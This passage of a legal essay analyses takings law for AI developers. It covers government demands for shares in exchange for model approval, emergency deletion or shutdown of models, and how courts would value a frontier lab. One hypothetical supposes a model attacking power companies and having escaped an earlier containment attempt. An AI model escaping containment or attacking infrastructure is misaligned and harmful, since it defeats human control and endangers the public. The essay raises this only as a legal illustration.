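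Techdirt's argument is strongest on the discount, worth about $1.9 billion, and on the use of grant money to buy stock. But in return, the government gave up its rights to reclaim Intel's earlier grants and to share in profits from them, and it took no board seat. Intel's board also accepted the deal, which makes a takings claim difficult even if the pressure was improper.

The administration obtained later stakes in several ways. It has used the Defense Production Act and converted federal loans into shares, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. It obtained a golden share in US Steel while deciding whether to approve the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. In May 2026 it announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) contrasts these holdings with the 2008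 bank rescues, which had a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel.

Discussion of government stakes then extended to AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public". On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% and had proposed that its rivals do the same. Reuters could not verify the report, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. As of July, the White House had released no details of any plan for stakes in AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*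 (2026).

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, argue that a company dependent on federal contracts and approvals cannot negotiate such deals on ordinary market terms. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suspect instead that AI companies use shares to bribe the administration into delaying regulation. If Bearer-Friend and Polcz are right, the company has no takings claim, though the public may have been cheated.

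### Four cases about building permits

The Supreme Court has developed its rules on demands for property mainly in disputes over land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission would permit this only if they let the public walk across their beachfront. It said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the beach would not help people on the road see the water. The Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit, and it called a demand without that connection "extortion".

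*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand in exchange for a permit. An Oregon city told the owner of a plumbing and electrical supply store that she could expand only if she gave up land for flood control and a bicycle path. Both demands were related to the expansion, which would increase runoff and traffic, but the city had not shown that they were roughly proportional to the expansion's effects. The Court required an individualized finding of rough proportionality, though not a precise calculation.

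In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner was denied a permit after he refused to pay for work on public wetlands miles away. The Court held that the same tests apply when the government demands money and when it denies the permit. But an owner who rejects the demand has lost no property, so the Takings Clause does not entitle him to just compensation for the denial. Any damages have to come from another law. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a dispute over a $23,420 traffic fee for a single home, the Court unanimously applied the rules to conditions set by legislation. It did not decide whether a fee set for a whole class of projects needs the same individual justification.

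Land permits worried the Court because an official with discretion over a valuable project can demand property the government would otherwise have to buy. Owners will often agree, since the permit is worth more to them than the strip of land. An AI developer waiting for permission to release a model is in the same position. But in *Koontz* the Court stressed the link between the demand for money and a specific parcel of land, and it has never applied these tests to a demand for company shares.

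### Shares for a grant, contract or license

Model approval is the closest match to a building permit. Suppose a regulator would approve the example lab's next model only in return for 5% of its shares. The government could argue that its votes as a shareholder would help prevent dangerous releases, but it could already refuse approval. A better argument is that the shares would compensate for the jobs the model eliminates. That would connect the demand to a harm from the model, but under *Dolan* the regulator would still have to show that the shares, worth $25 billion, were roughly proportional to that harm. A requirement to carry insurance against damage the model might cause would be far easier to defend.

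*Cedar Point* helps the lab because it applied the requirements of connection and proportion generally to licenses and registrations that the government grants on condition of access to property. The government would cite *Monsanto*, which allowed it to require disclosure as a condition of selling pesticides. But disclosure helped officials and the public judge whether a pesticide was safe, while a regulator would learn little about a lab's models by owning part of the lab. A court should therefore apply the *Nollan* test, though this would extend existing law.

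Developers have less protection when the government asks for shares in return for other federal benefits. Nobody has a right to a new grant, and an agency that offers money for shares is essentially buying them. Similarly, a developer that refuses to give shares for a new contract loses only business it was never owed. But if the government already owes a developer money and asks for shares before it will pay, the developer's natural claim would be for breach of contract.

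In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licenses. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a developer forced to give the government shares in return for an export license might have a stronger claim under that ban than under the Takings Clause.

Officials also need legal authority to demand shares. Huddleston and DeHaven note that the administration's deals have no clear government-wide statutory basis. Without statutory authority, the developer could sue for an illegal exaction, and the developer's consent would be no defense, at least in the AIG trial judge's view.

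### When pressure defeats consent

An owner who freely gives up property has no takings claim, and hard bargaining does not make an agreement involuntary. A company that claims duress must normally show that it accepted the terms against its will, had no reasonable alternative, and did so because of the other side's wrongful acts. The government's threat to block a model that satisfies every published rule might meet that test, but a threat to buy from a competitor does not.

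The reported OpenAI offer shows how hard this would be to prove. A week before the offer was reported, the company had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, so it had reason to seek the administration's goodwill. But OpenAI had itself suggested a public wealth fund in April, and it reportedly urged competitors to give up similar stakes. A government lawyer would use both facts to argue that the company wanted the deal.

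Officials might also put pressure on a third party. In *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), car dealers said the government had made General Motors and Chrysler end the dealers' franchises as a condition of the 2009 rescue. The Federal Circuit held that the government can be responsible for a taking carried out by a third party if the government's influence on that party was "coercive rather than merely persuasive". The court did not decide whether the rescue terms were coercive, because that depended on facts the trial court had not yet examined. In an earlier case, the same court had found no coercion when federal grants encouraged California to restrict cigarette vending machines.

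Suppose officials told the example lab's cloud supplier to cut the lab off until the lab gave up a 5% stake, and said the supplier would lose its federal contracts if it did not comply. The lab could use *A & D* to sue the United States even if no official had contacted it directly. If officials instead offered the supplier a tax break for favoring labs with public shareholders, the vending machine case suggests that the lab would lose. In either case, the lab should keep evidence of what it was told and which other suppliers it tried, because a court would want to know whether the lab could have refused to give up the stake.

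### If the board agrees and shareholders object

A board can issue new shares but cannot give away shares that investors already own. If the lab's nonprofit donated 50 million of its own shares, the other holders would lose nothing and have no claim. If the board issued new shares instead, every existing holder would lose some value, but under the AIG ruling the claim against the government would usually belong to the lab.

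Shareholders could instead sue the directors on the lab's behalf for giving away its stock. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions and allow companies to make gifts of reasonable size, but $25 billion might be too much. Directors would defend the gift by citing what the company got in return, such as faster approvals or protection from a worse law. If they said that officials had threatened the company, they would strengthen its case against the government but make the transfer look less voluntary.

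### What a 5% stake would cost the owners

The example lab would issue about 52.6 million new shares to give the government a 5% stake for nothing. The share price would fall from $500 to $475, and the original owners would lose $25 billion. What they could recover depends on how the government obtained the shares.

| Route | What the lab receives | Owners' loss | Most plausible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
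| Gift | Nothing | $25 billion | Against the directors |
| Purchase at the market price | $500 a share | None | None |
| Purchase at Intel's discount | About $413 a share | $4.4 billion | For the discount, if officials coerced the sale |
| Exchange for a grant already owed | Money it was due anyway | $25 billion | Breach of the original promise |
| Condition of model approval | Permission to release a model | $25 billion | Unconstitutional condition |

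The grant figure assumes investors were certain the government would pay. Suppose instead that the government had promised the lab $20 billion, but investors saw only an even chance of payment, so the share price included just $10 billion of it. A deal that guaranteed the full amount would raise the lab's value to $510 billion. The original owners' 95% would be worth $484.5 billion, and their loss would fall to $15.5 billion.

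If a model would earn only $10 billion, the lab should refuse to give up $25 billion of stock to get it approved. It would agree only if it expected trouble with later models too, and evidence that it had been threatened with this would be its best proof of coercion. But if the lab refused and the regulator blocked the model, under *Koontz* it could not claim the $25 billion, because it would still have the shares. It would have to ask a court to overturn the regulator's decision, and the model would lose value to newer competitors in the meantime.

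## When the government may destroy or disable property without paying

In an emergency, officials might want to delete a model, switch it off or lock the building it runs in, rather than demand shares or a license and expect the company to carry on. The owners could lose as much as they would in a seizure and still receive nothing, because the government has three possible defenses to a compensation claim when it acts to end a danger.

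| Defense | What the government argues | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public necessity | An emergency left officials no choice | The danger must be immediate and the response necessary |
| Police power | Lawmakers may stop property from harming the public | Courts disagree about how far this reaches |
| Limits on title | The owner never had a right to keep or use the property this way | The limit must be older than the dispute |

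The police power is a government's general authority to protect public health, safety and morals. Strictly speaking, only the states have it, but courts apply the same idea to federal laws.

### Oil terminals and a merchant's wagons

In December 1941, as Japanese troops advanced on Manila, the US Army told Caltex and other oil companies that it had requisitioned their fuel terminals there. On December 31, as the Japanese entered the city, Army engineers blew up the terminals and destroyed the remaining fuel. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals.

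In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held, 7–2, that the government owed nothing more to the companies whose oil terminals the Army had destroyed. Chief Justice Vinson wrote that the property "was destroyed, not appropriated for subsequent use". He thought it irrelevant that the Army had called its order a requisition. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He argued that the Army had destroyed the terminals to help win the war, not because they were a nuisance, and so had put them to public use as surely as if it had requisitioned food.

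The majority had to distinguish *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851). During the Mexican War, the Army forced a New York merchant, Manuel Harmony, to bring his wagons, mules and goods on a 300-mile march to Chihuahua. Soldiers used the wagons and mules in a battle, and the Mexican authorities confiscated the goods after the Army left. A jury awarded Harmony $90,806.44 against Colonel Mitchell, the officer who had carried out the order, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment. Chief Justice Taney wrote that if an officer took property in a real emergency, or destroyed it to keep it from the enemy, the officer would not be liable but the government would have to compensate the owner in full. A century later, Vinson dismissed that language as broader than the case required, because the Army had wanted Harmony's property for its own use.

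Military strikes abroad are even harder to challenge. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which the Clinton administration linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied any link and sought $50 million. The Federal Circuit dismissed their claim in 2004 because it held that courts could not review the President's decision to treat the plant as enemy property. The example lab might face the same defense if American forces bombed a foreign data center where it rented chips, though the defense would be weak if the data center were in Virginia.

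### How near the danger must be

The current federal test comes from a case about wildfires. In 2008 the Forest Service fought fires in a California national forest by burning timber that might have fed them. It destroyed 1,782 acres of private timber worth about $6.6 million, and the owners said the wildfires would never have reached their land. A trial court dismissed their claim because the Forest Service had been fighting a fire.

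In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Federal Circuit reinstated a company's claim for trees the Forest Service had burned while fighting a wildfire. The court held that, to avoid paying, the government must show an actual emergency, an imminent danger and "a response that is actually necessary". Only about 2% of the forest was burning at the time, and the judges asked why the Forest Service had not burned its own trees instead.

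The decision did not settle what "necessary" means. Back in the trial court, the owners argued that it meant the only feasible option, and the government that a reasonable choice on the information then available was enough. The court found the facts too disputed to decide without a trial, according to Midpage's *TrinCo Investment Company v. United States*, a case summary. *Mitchell* partly supports both sides. Taney would judge an officer by the facts as they appeared at the time, so a reasonable mistake would not make the officer liable. But he approved a jury instruction that excluded "remote or contingent" dangers.

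An official who disables a model while it is breaking into hospital networks is responding to an emergency, but one who deletes a model because terrorists might misuse it next year probably is not.

### The house in McKinney

The Manila terminals would have been lost whatever the Army did, but Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, was in no danger until a fugitive hid there with a kidnapped girl in July 2020. He released her but told the police he planned to shoot it out. Officers fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open its doors and flattened the fence, causing about $50,000 of damage. Baker's insurer and the city both refused to pay for the damage the police caused. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It held that the Takings Clause requires no payment when officers in an active emergency must damage property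 to prevent imminent harm to people.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in *Baker v. City of McKinney* in November 2024. Justice Sotomayor (2024), joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had never squarely decided whether officials can use the police power to make one owner bear such a cost. She thought the older cases suggested an exception to the compensation requirement for inevitable destruction. She described the damage to Baker's house as "necessary, but not inevitable", so she considered it an open question whether the exception applied.

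Baker eventually won under the Texas Constitution. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld an award of $60,000 plus interest, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which represented her. Owners suing the United States could not rely on a state constitution, because state constitutions do not bind the federal government.

The federal question is still unsettled. On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear three more cases (*Order List*, 2026). One came from Amy Hadley of South Bend, Indiana. Police had fired 30 tear gas canisters into her home while looking for a fugitive who had never been there, according to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026). Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch again wanted the lower courts to develop the issue first, and complained that few of those courts had explained the source of a police-power exception.

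Hadley's reply brief in *Hadley v. City of South Bend* (2026) counts three federal appeals courts that exempt uses of the police power from compensation and two that exempt them only when necessary. The first group includes the Federal Circuit, which would hear an AI developer's appeal. State courts can disagree. According to inversecondemnation's *SWAT takings*, Georgia's highest court held in September 2026 that a valid use of the police power does not automatically defeat an owner's claim.

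### Breweries, cedars and coal

The police-power defense goes back to *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Peter Mugler had built a brewery for $10,000 before Kansas banned alcohol, and the ban left it worth at most $2,500. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because a law that stops an owner from using property to injure the community does not take it for public use.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) went further because the owners had done nothing harmful. Virginia's red cedars carried a fungus that did not harm them but ruined nearby apple orchards. The state ordered owners to cut their cedars down. They could keep the wood, and a court allowed them $100 for the cost of felling, but they received nothing for the lost trees. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. It reasoned that Virginia could not protect both kinds of tree and could choose to save the more valuable apples,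 whether or not the cedars were legally a nuisance.

In *Keystone*, the 1987 coal case, the Court relied partly on this line of decisions because mining under houses threatened public safety. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that the Court had never used the nuisance exception to allow the government to eliminate the whole value of a piece of property.

The Federal Circuit has applied the defense to property the government kept. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors seized about $150,000 of prescription drugs as evidence against a pharmacy and held them until they expired. The wholesaler that owned the drugs recovered nothing, though nobody had accused it of a crime. A frontier model goes out of date about as fast as the drugs did, so an agency that held the weights as evidence for a year or two could cost the example lab billions of dollars.

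A broad reading of *AmeriSource* would exempt almost anything the government does outside a formal condemnation from the duty to pay. That seems hard to reconcile with the raisin case, where the taking was part of a market regulation. The Federal Circuit itself asked in *TrinCo* whether there had been an emergency, not just which power the Forest Service was using.

### Bump stocks and the limits of title

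After a gunman killed dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decided that bump stocks, which let a semiautomatic rifle fire much faster, were machine guns. Congress had banned private possession of new machine guns in 1986, so owners had until March 2019 to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in, without payment. The ATF had earlier told manufacturers that similar devices were legal.

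In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected the owners' takings claim. The trial court had relied on the police power, but the Federal Circuit held that the 1986 ban, including the ATF's authority to interpret it, had limited the owners' title from the day they bought the devices. The government owed them no payment because they had never had the right they claimed to have lost.

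*Garland v. Cargill* (2024) removed the basis for that reasoning. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that a bump stock does not turn a rifle into a machine gun, so the 1986 ban had never covered the devices. The government could still argue that the ATF's order was unauthorized and therefore could not be a taking, the rule that defeated the takings claim at AIG's trial. But two months after *Cargill*, the Federal Circuit let landlords bring a takings claim over a pandemic eviction ban, even though the Supreme Court had concluded that the ban probably exceeded the agency's authority. Bump-stock owners could have relied on that decision, but the six-year deadline for suing the United States passed in 2025 for anyone who had destroyed a device by the original date.

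*McCutchen* remains a useful guide to what Congress could do about AI in advance. If a statute banned possession of models with certain abilities, a lab that later trained one would hold it subject to that ban. An agency would still have to read the statute correctly. A ban passed after the lab had finished its model would be new law rather than an existing limit on the lab's title.

Without such a statute, the government would have to find a limit on the owner's rights in older law. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), about a print shop that police wrecked while pursuing a fugitive, Judge Friedland reasoned that every owner holds property subject to the police's old privilege to search and make arrests. Under *Cedar Point*, owners also never had a right to maintain a nuisance. Nobody has a right to run software that breaks into other people's computers, so officials could stop the example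 lab's model from doing that, but they would not necessarily be allowed to delete a model that also has thousands of lawful uses.

### Deleting, switching off and sealing

Suppose the example lab's best model, which would earn $10 billion in its one year on the market, starts attacking power companies from the lab's servers. Officials cut its network connection and then delete every copy of the weights. Cutting the connection would easily pass the *TrinCo* test. Deletion might not, because officials could have stored the weights securely instead. They would need evidence that nothing short of deletion would work, such as the model having already escaped an earlier attempt to contain it.

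The nearest parallel to *Caltex* would be deleting the weights to keep foreign spies from copying them. But the Japanese would have taken the terminals and left the companies with nothing, while a lab whose model is copied still has the original. If the theft would have cut the model's earnings from $10 billion to $4 billion, the lab would have lost $6 billion even without the deletion. On Sotomayor's reading of the older cases, the lab could still argue that the government owes it the remaining $4 billion, which only the deletion destroyed.

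The government would do better to rely on a law against dangerous models, since the Court in *Miller* did not require Virginia to prove that it had no alternative. The lab would keep its chips, code and training data, just as the cedar owners kept their land and timber.

An order to switch the model off is easier to defend than an order to destroy it because the lab keeps the file. If repairs took a month, the lab would lose about $830 million and probably recover none of it. But the necessity defense would apply only while the danger lasted. If officials kept a repaired model offline for the remaining eleven months, they would have to justify the order as ordinary regulation, under the same tests as an order to pause training.

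Sealing a data center also idles machines that pose no danger. Suppose the building would rent for $4 billion a year, the dangerous model runs on a tenth of the chips, and federal agents lock the doors for three months. If the agents could have isolated the affected machines on the first day, the lab should be able to claim three months' rent on the other nine-tenths, or $900 million. A cloud company that owned the building would have a more sympathetic case because, like Baker, it did nothing to cause the danger.

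### When officials keep the model

The government has a weaker case for not paying if it takes the same model away from the lab and runs it for intelligence work. Vinson denied payment in *Caltex* because the Army had not kept the terminals for later use. Merrill's principle that the government pays for what it builds into a public project also supports payment here.

The distinction is imperfect. Douglas had a point that destruction can serve the public as much as use does, and the owner's loss is the same either way. The government also sometimes keeps property without paying. It kept the wholesaler's drugs in *AmeriSource*, and the third case the Supreme Court declined to hear in October 2026 concerned Chicago's practice of selling cars over unpaid parking tickets and keeping the money. But the drugs were evidence of a crime, and the city justified the sales by the owners' failure to pay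 fines. An agency that declares a model too dangerous for anyone to run, and then runs it, has no comparable justification.

The difficult cases would develop gradually. An agency might keep the weights to learn why the model attacked the power companies, then test the model against foreign networks, then rely on it every day. Daily use looks like a taking, while studying the model for safety still looks like the last part of the emergency response. To prove a taking, the lab would need the agency's records of who ran the model and why, many of which would be secret.

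Even a successful claim might not be worth much. If a valid law already barred every private company from running the model, the lab had no lawful buyer for it. Courts also generally ignore what the government would have paid because of its own need for the model.

### A company's own warnings

Some of the government's best evidence comes from AI companies. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A court can consider a company's own statements as evidence against it.

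Warnings from the industry's own leaders would strongly support a police power defense, because the government mainly has to show that lawmakers reasonably saw a danger. They would do little to prove a limit on title, because fear of a technology doesn't show that the law prohibited owning it.

The lab's general warnings about AI would be weak evidence of necessity because they do not identify a specific model, attack or date. In *TrinCo*, even a real fire in the same forest was not enough to dismiss the owners' claim. The lab could add that federal agencies kept using its models after reading the same warnings. Treating such warnings as proof of an emergency would also give companies a reason to stop publishing them.

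The lab's own safety rules would cause it more trouble. Many developers publish lists of the abilities that would make them halt a model until they had better safeguards. Suppose the example lab had promised to shut down any model that could break into a power grid unaided, and its own tests had found that ability the day before officials arrived. The lab would then have difficulty calling the danger remote.

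## How a court would value a frontier AI company

If none of these defenses succeeds, the government owes the owners the fair market value of what it took, and a court has to determine that value. Judges developed most of the valuation rules in disputes over land, boats and small businesses, and those rules mainly stop owners from claiming too much. They are less useful for valuing a company like the example lab, whose value depends mostly on what it might become.

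### What the owner lost

In *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910), Justice Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". The city had laid out a street across a corner of the Chamber's land. The Chamber could do little with that corner because a wharf company already had rights of way, light and air over it. The two sides agreed that the compensation would be $60,000 if the law ignored the wharf company's rights and $5,000 if it did not. The city won, so it owed $5,000.

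A court would therefore take the example lab's obligations into account when valuing it. If the lab had promised a cloud company a tenth of its revenue until 2032, a buyer would pay less for the lab, so the government would owe less compensation.

In *Kimball Laundry*, the Supreme Court added that owners can recover only value that would pass to a buyer. They must bear the loss of anything personal, such as an attachment to the property, as part of "the burden of common citizenship". A nonprofit that runs a lab to make AI safer would receive nothing for the loss of that mission. But transferable value can be intangible. When cities took over private waterworks and kept them running, they had to pay for going-concern value as well as the pipes. An agency that seized the lab to operate it would also have to pay for its going-concern value.

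Much of the lab's going-concern value depends on researchers who could resign. A private buyer would probably expect most of them to stay. If the seizure caused a third of them to leave, the government could not deduct the resulting loss in value from its payment, because the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olson v. United States* (1934) excludes changes in value caused by the taking.

*Olson* also limits claims based on a property's future uses. A 1925 treaty let Canada and the United States raise the water level of the Lake of the Woods, on the Minnesota border, and the federal government had to acquire the right to flood the shore. The landowners argued that their land was valuable as part of a reservoir for power companies. One of them claimed about $44,000 and received $880, which reflected the land's value for farming. The Court held that compensation takes account of a property's most profitable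 future use as far as that prospect affects its market price. It excludes events that are possible but not "reasonably probable". No private buyer could have assembled the reservoir, because the shoreline lay in two countries and belonged to more than a thousand people, as well as to Indian tribes and several governments.

### Value the government created

If investors bid up the example lab's shares because they expected a generous federal takeover, a court would ignore the increase. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to land in *United States v. Miller* (1943). In August 1937, Congress committed the government to a reclamation project in northern California that would flood a railroad line. One likely new route crossed brush land where developers had begun building a settlement called Boomtown. When the government took part of that land in December 1938, the owners wanted its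 full price on that date. The Court excluded any increase after August 1937 that came from the likelihood of a taking, because buyers would only have been betting on what the government would have to pay.

The government's own purchases can also raise prices, but it does not owe owners the increase caused by its emergency demand. The U.S. Supreme Court called this increase "hold-up value" in *United States v. Cors* (1949). Cors bought a worn-out Coast Guard tug for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 repairing it. The government requisitioned it that October. The Court of Claims valued the tug at $15,500 and found that the war had added $5,000 of this, partly through the government's need for ships and partly through heavier traffic in New York harbor. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not worked out how much of the $5,000 came from the government's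 emergency demand. The government would still have owed any increase that came from a general rise in prices.

Suppose the example lab's chips were worth $40 billion, and federal agencies buying chips for a national AI project pushed their value up to $50 billion. If the government then seized the lab's chips for the same project, it would owe $40 billion. If private demand had caused the increase, the government would owe $50 billion.

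*United States v. Fuller* (1973) could reduce the compensation an AI company receives. The government had taken 920 acres of an Arizona cattle ranch, which were worth more because the ranchers also had revocable permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government did not have to pay for that extra value. Justice Rehnquist wrote that earlier cases went far toward establishing a broader principle, under which the government may not have to pay for value that it created or "might have destroyed" with powers other than eminent domain. That principle could cover much of an AI lab's value, because Congress could destroy it by restricting exports or the release of new models. But Rehnquist warned against taking the principle to its logical conclusion, and said that the government must still pay for the value a nearby post office adds to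 land.

### Auction prices after *Pung*

Owners may not always be entitled to market value. Isabella County, Michigan, foreclosed on the Pung family's home over $2,241.93 of property tax and sold it at auction for $76,008, though the county had assessed it at $194,400. The family wanted the market value minus the tax. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that the owner of a home sold for unpaid tax is entitled only to what is left of the sale price after the tax is paid, at least if the county conducted the sale fairly by historical standards.

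If the government seized the example lab and auctioned it to an approved buyer for $350 billion, it might cite *Pung* and offer the owners only that amount. That argument should fail, because the Court relied on the long history of tax sales and on taxpayers' usual ability to avoid such a sale by borrowing or by selling the property themselves. The Court also described market value as the default when the government takes property for public use. In inversecondemnation's *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026), the family's own lawyers also read the decision as limited to tax sales. *Pung* would matter more if Congress taxed AI companies and the government sold a lab's assets to collect an unpaid bill.

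The Court also repeated that another measure may be appropriate if market value is too difficult to determine or if awarding it would be manifestly unjust. The government could argue that a frontier lab's market value is too difficult to determine, but this would be hard to maintain if the company's shares trade every day.

### Share prices and the date of the taking

*Kimball Laundry* treats the market price as strong evidence of value when similar property is often traded. For a public company, a court can multiply the share price by the number of shares. This method still leaves much open to dispute, as Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market show.

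Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion that day, the most in any public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The stock closed 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The next day, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reported the higher total of $119.5 billion. By November 24 the stock was below the offer price, and the company had lost nearly $500 billion in market value (Duprey, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, 2026). The December 4 price in the table comes from *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026).

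| Date in 2026 | Share price | Reported value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| February, private funding round | Not traded | $380 billion |
| Early November, target for the offering | Not traded | $1.4 trillion |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, highest price | $114.99 | More than $2 trillion |
| November 19, close | About $97 | $1.3 trillion |
| November 24 | Below $83 | Not reported |
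| December 4, close | $91.88 | Not reported |

A $3.49 difference in share price is much too small to explain the gap between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The lower figure, from ABC 10 News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026), implies about 13.5 billion shares. CBS News's $2 trillion figure implies more than 17 billion, probably because it includes stock options and other shares the company had not yet issued. A court would have to decide how to count these before it could calculate the company's value from its share price.

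The date of the taking can greatly change the compensation. If the Pentagon had seized Anthropic when Hegseth's deadline passed in February, a court would probably have started from $380 billion. Interest at 5% would have added about $14 billion by late November, but by then the company was worth about a trillion dollars more than in February. On December 4 alone, the stock rose almost 11%, which added about $120 billion to the company's value on the lower share count.

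The price investors paid is irrelevant, because under *Olson* the property is protected and not its cost. If the government had taken Anthropic shares at $91.88, people who bought at $114.99 would have lost money, while those who invested in February would have made a large profit.

Technology shares were falling that autumn. Anthropic ended its first day of public trading valued at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), well below the $2 trillion that investors had earlier expected (Tangermann 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Owners normally bear a fall of that kind. The government could therefore save hundreds of billions of dollars by taking over the company after a market slump, as long as its takeover plans had not caused the slump.

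Share prices also reflect sales of small stakes. At $83 a share, the initial $81.3 billion bought at most about 7% of Anthropic. Those buyers were probably among the investors most optimistic about the company, and the government would argue that nobody could have sold the other 93% at the same price.

### Funding rounds and preferred shares

A private lab has no daily share price, so a court would look at its latest funding round. The price from that round may be many months old by the date of the taking. The investors may also be suppliers that expect the lab to spend the money on their chips or cloud services, so they might pay more for its shares than other buyers would. The government would argue that the extra amount is not transferable value.

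Investors in private companies often buy preferred shares. If the company is sold, these shares may entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The usual headline valuation prices every share as if it had this protection. Suppose the example lab's $500 price came from a sale of 50 million preferred shares, and an appraiser valued the other 950 million shares at $450 each. The lab would then be worth $452.5 billion, compared with a headline valuation of $500 billion. Preferred shares usually become ordinary ones when a company goes public, so this problem mostly affects private labs.

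### The premium for control

Buyers of a whole public company commonly pay 20% to 40% more than its market price. Porcaro expects shareholders to ask for such a premium if the government seizes their company. A 30% premium would raise the price of the example lab from $500 billion to $650 billion.

The owners could reasonably argue for a premium, because the government would be taking the entire lab and the right comparison is what a willing buyer would pay for all of it. But part of that premium often reflects a particular buyer's plans to combine the lab with its own business or cut duplicated costs, and other buyers might not offer it. Few companies could afford a leading lab, and antitrust regulators might block the ones that could. A court should require evidence that a real buyer could have completed the deal, just as *Olson* required evidence that somebody else could have built the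 reservoir.

Ordinary shareholders in the example lab do not control it, since the nonprofit appoints the board. Under *Boston Chamber of Commerce*, the government could also argue that it need not pay them for control they never had.

### Cash-flow forecasts and comparable sales

When there is no reliable market price, experts often use a discounted cash flow analysis. They forecast how much cash the business will produce each year, then reduce each amount using an annual discount rate that reflects the delay and the risk. The rate makes a large difference when the profits are far away. A trillion dollars received in ten years is worth $386 billion today at a rate of 10%, but $247 billion at 15%.

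In *Kimball Laundry*, the Supreme Court permitted this kind of reasoning but warned that forecasts from past earnings assume that the past will continue. That assumption is of little use for frontier AI companies. According to Tangermann, Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025 while its revenue grew twelvefold. The Court also did not want juries to rely on "sophistical and abstruse formulas". The Court of Federal Claims has no juries, so its judges could use complicated models more freely, but they would still need a reason to believe the inputs.

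The fourth method is to look at what buyers paid for similar companies. The example lab is worth 12.5 times its annual revenue. If a similar lab sold for 20 times revenue, the owners would argue for $800 billion. But very few companies are similar enough. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June at $1.75 trillion, but that valuation includes its rocket business.

Comparable sales are even less reliable if investors expect one lab to capture most of the profits from AI. A high price for another company might then mean buyers expect it to beat the example lab, which would make the example lab worth less. Sales of neighboring houses do not have this problem, because one house can rise in value without lowering the value of the next. Two labs with the same revenue could also have very different chances of success.

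### A small chance of enormous profit

Suppose the owners' expert thinks the example lab will either dominate a huge new market, become one of several large and profitable companies, or fall behind and be worth little more than its chips. The values in the table are present values, so they already account for delay. The government's expert disagrees only about the chance of dominance.

| Outcome | Value today | Owners' probability | Contribution | Government's probability | Contribution |
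|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | $8 trillion | 5% | $400 billion | 2.5% | $200 billion |
| Ordinary success | $600 billion | 35% | $210 billion | 35% | $210 billion |
| Falling behind | $50 billion | 60% | $30 billion | 62.5% | $31 billion |
| **Total** | | | **$640 billion** | | **$441 billion** |

Moving 2.5 percentage points of probability from the best outcome, dominance, to the worst reduces the price by $199 billion. No evidence could reliably show whether the chance of dominance is 5% or 2.5%, so two informed people could agree on almost everything and still differ by that amount. In *Miller*, the Supreme Court said that valuing property that rarely sells is at best "a guess by informed persons".

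The market price of $500 billion lies between the two totals. With the same middle outcome, it implies investors see about a 3.2% chance of dominance. Both experts' probabilities are close enough to that figure that neither expert could show the market was wrong. If the lab's shares traded freely, a court should start from the market price and use the forecasts only as a check.

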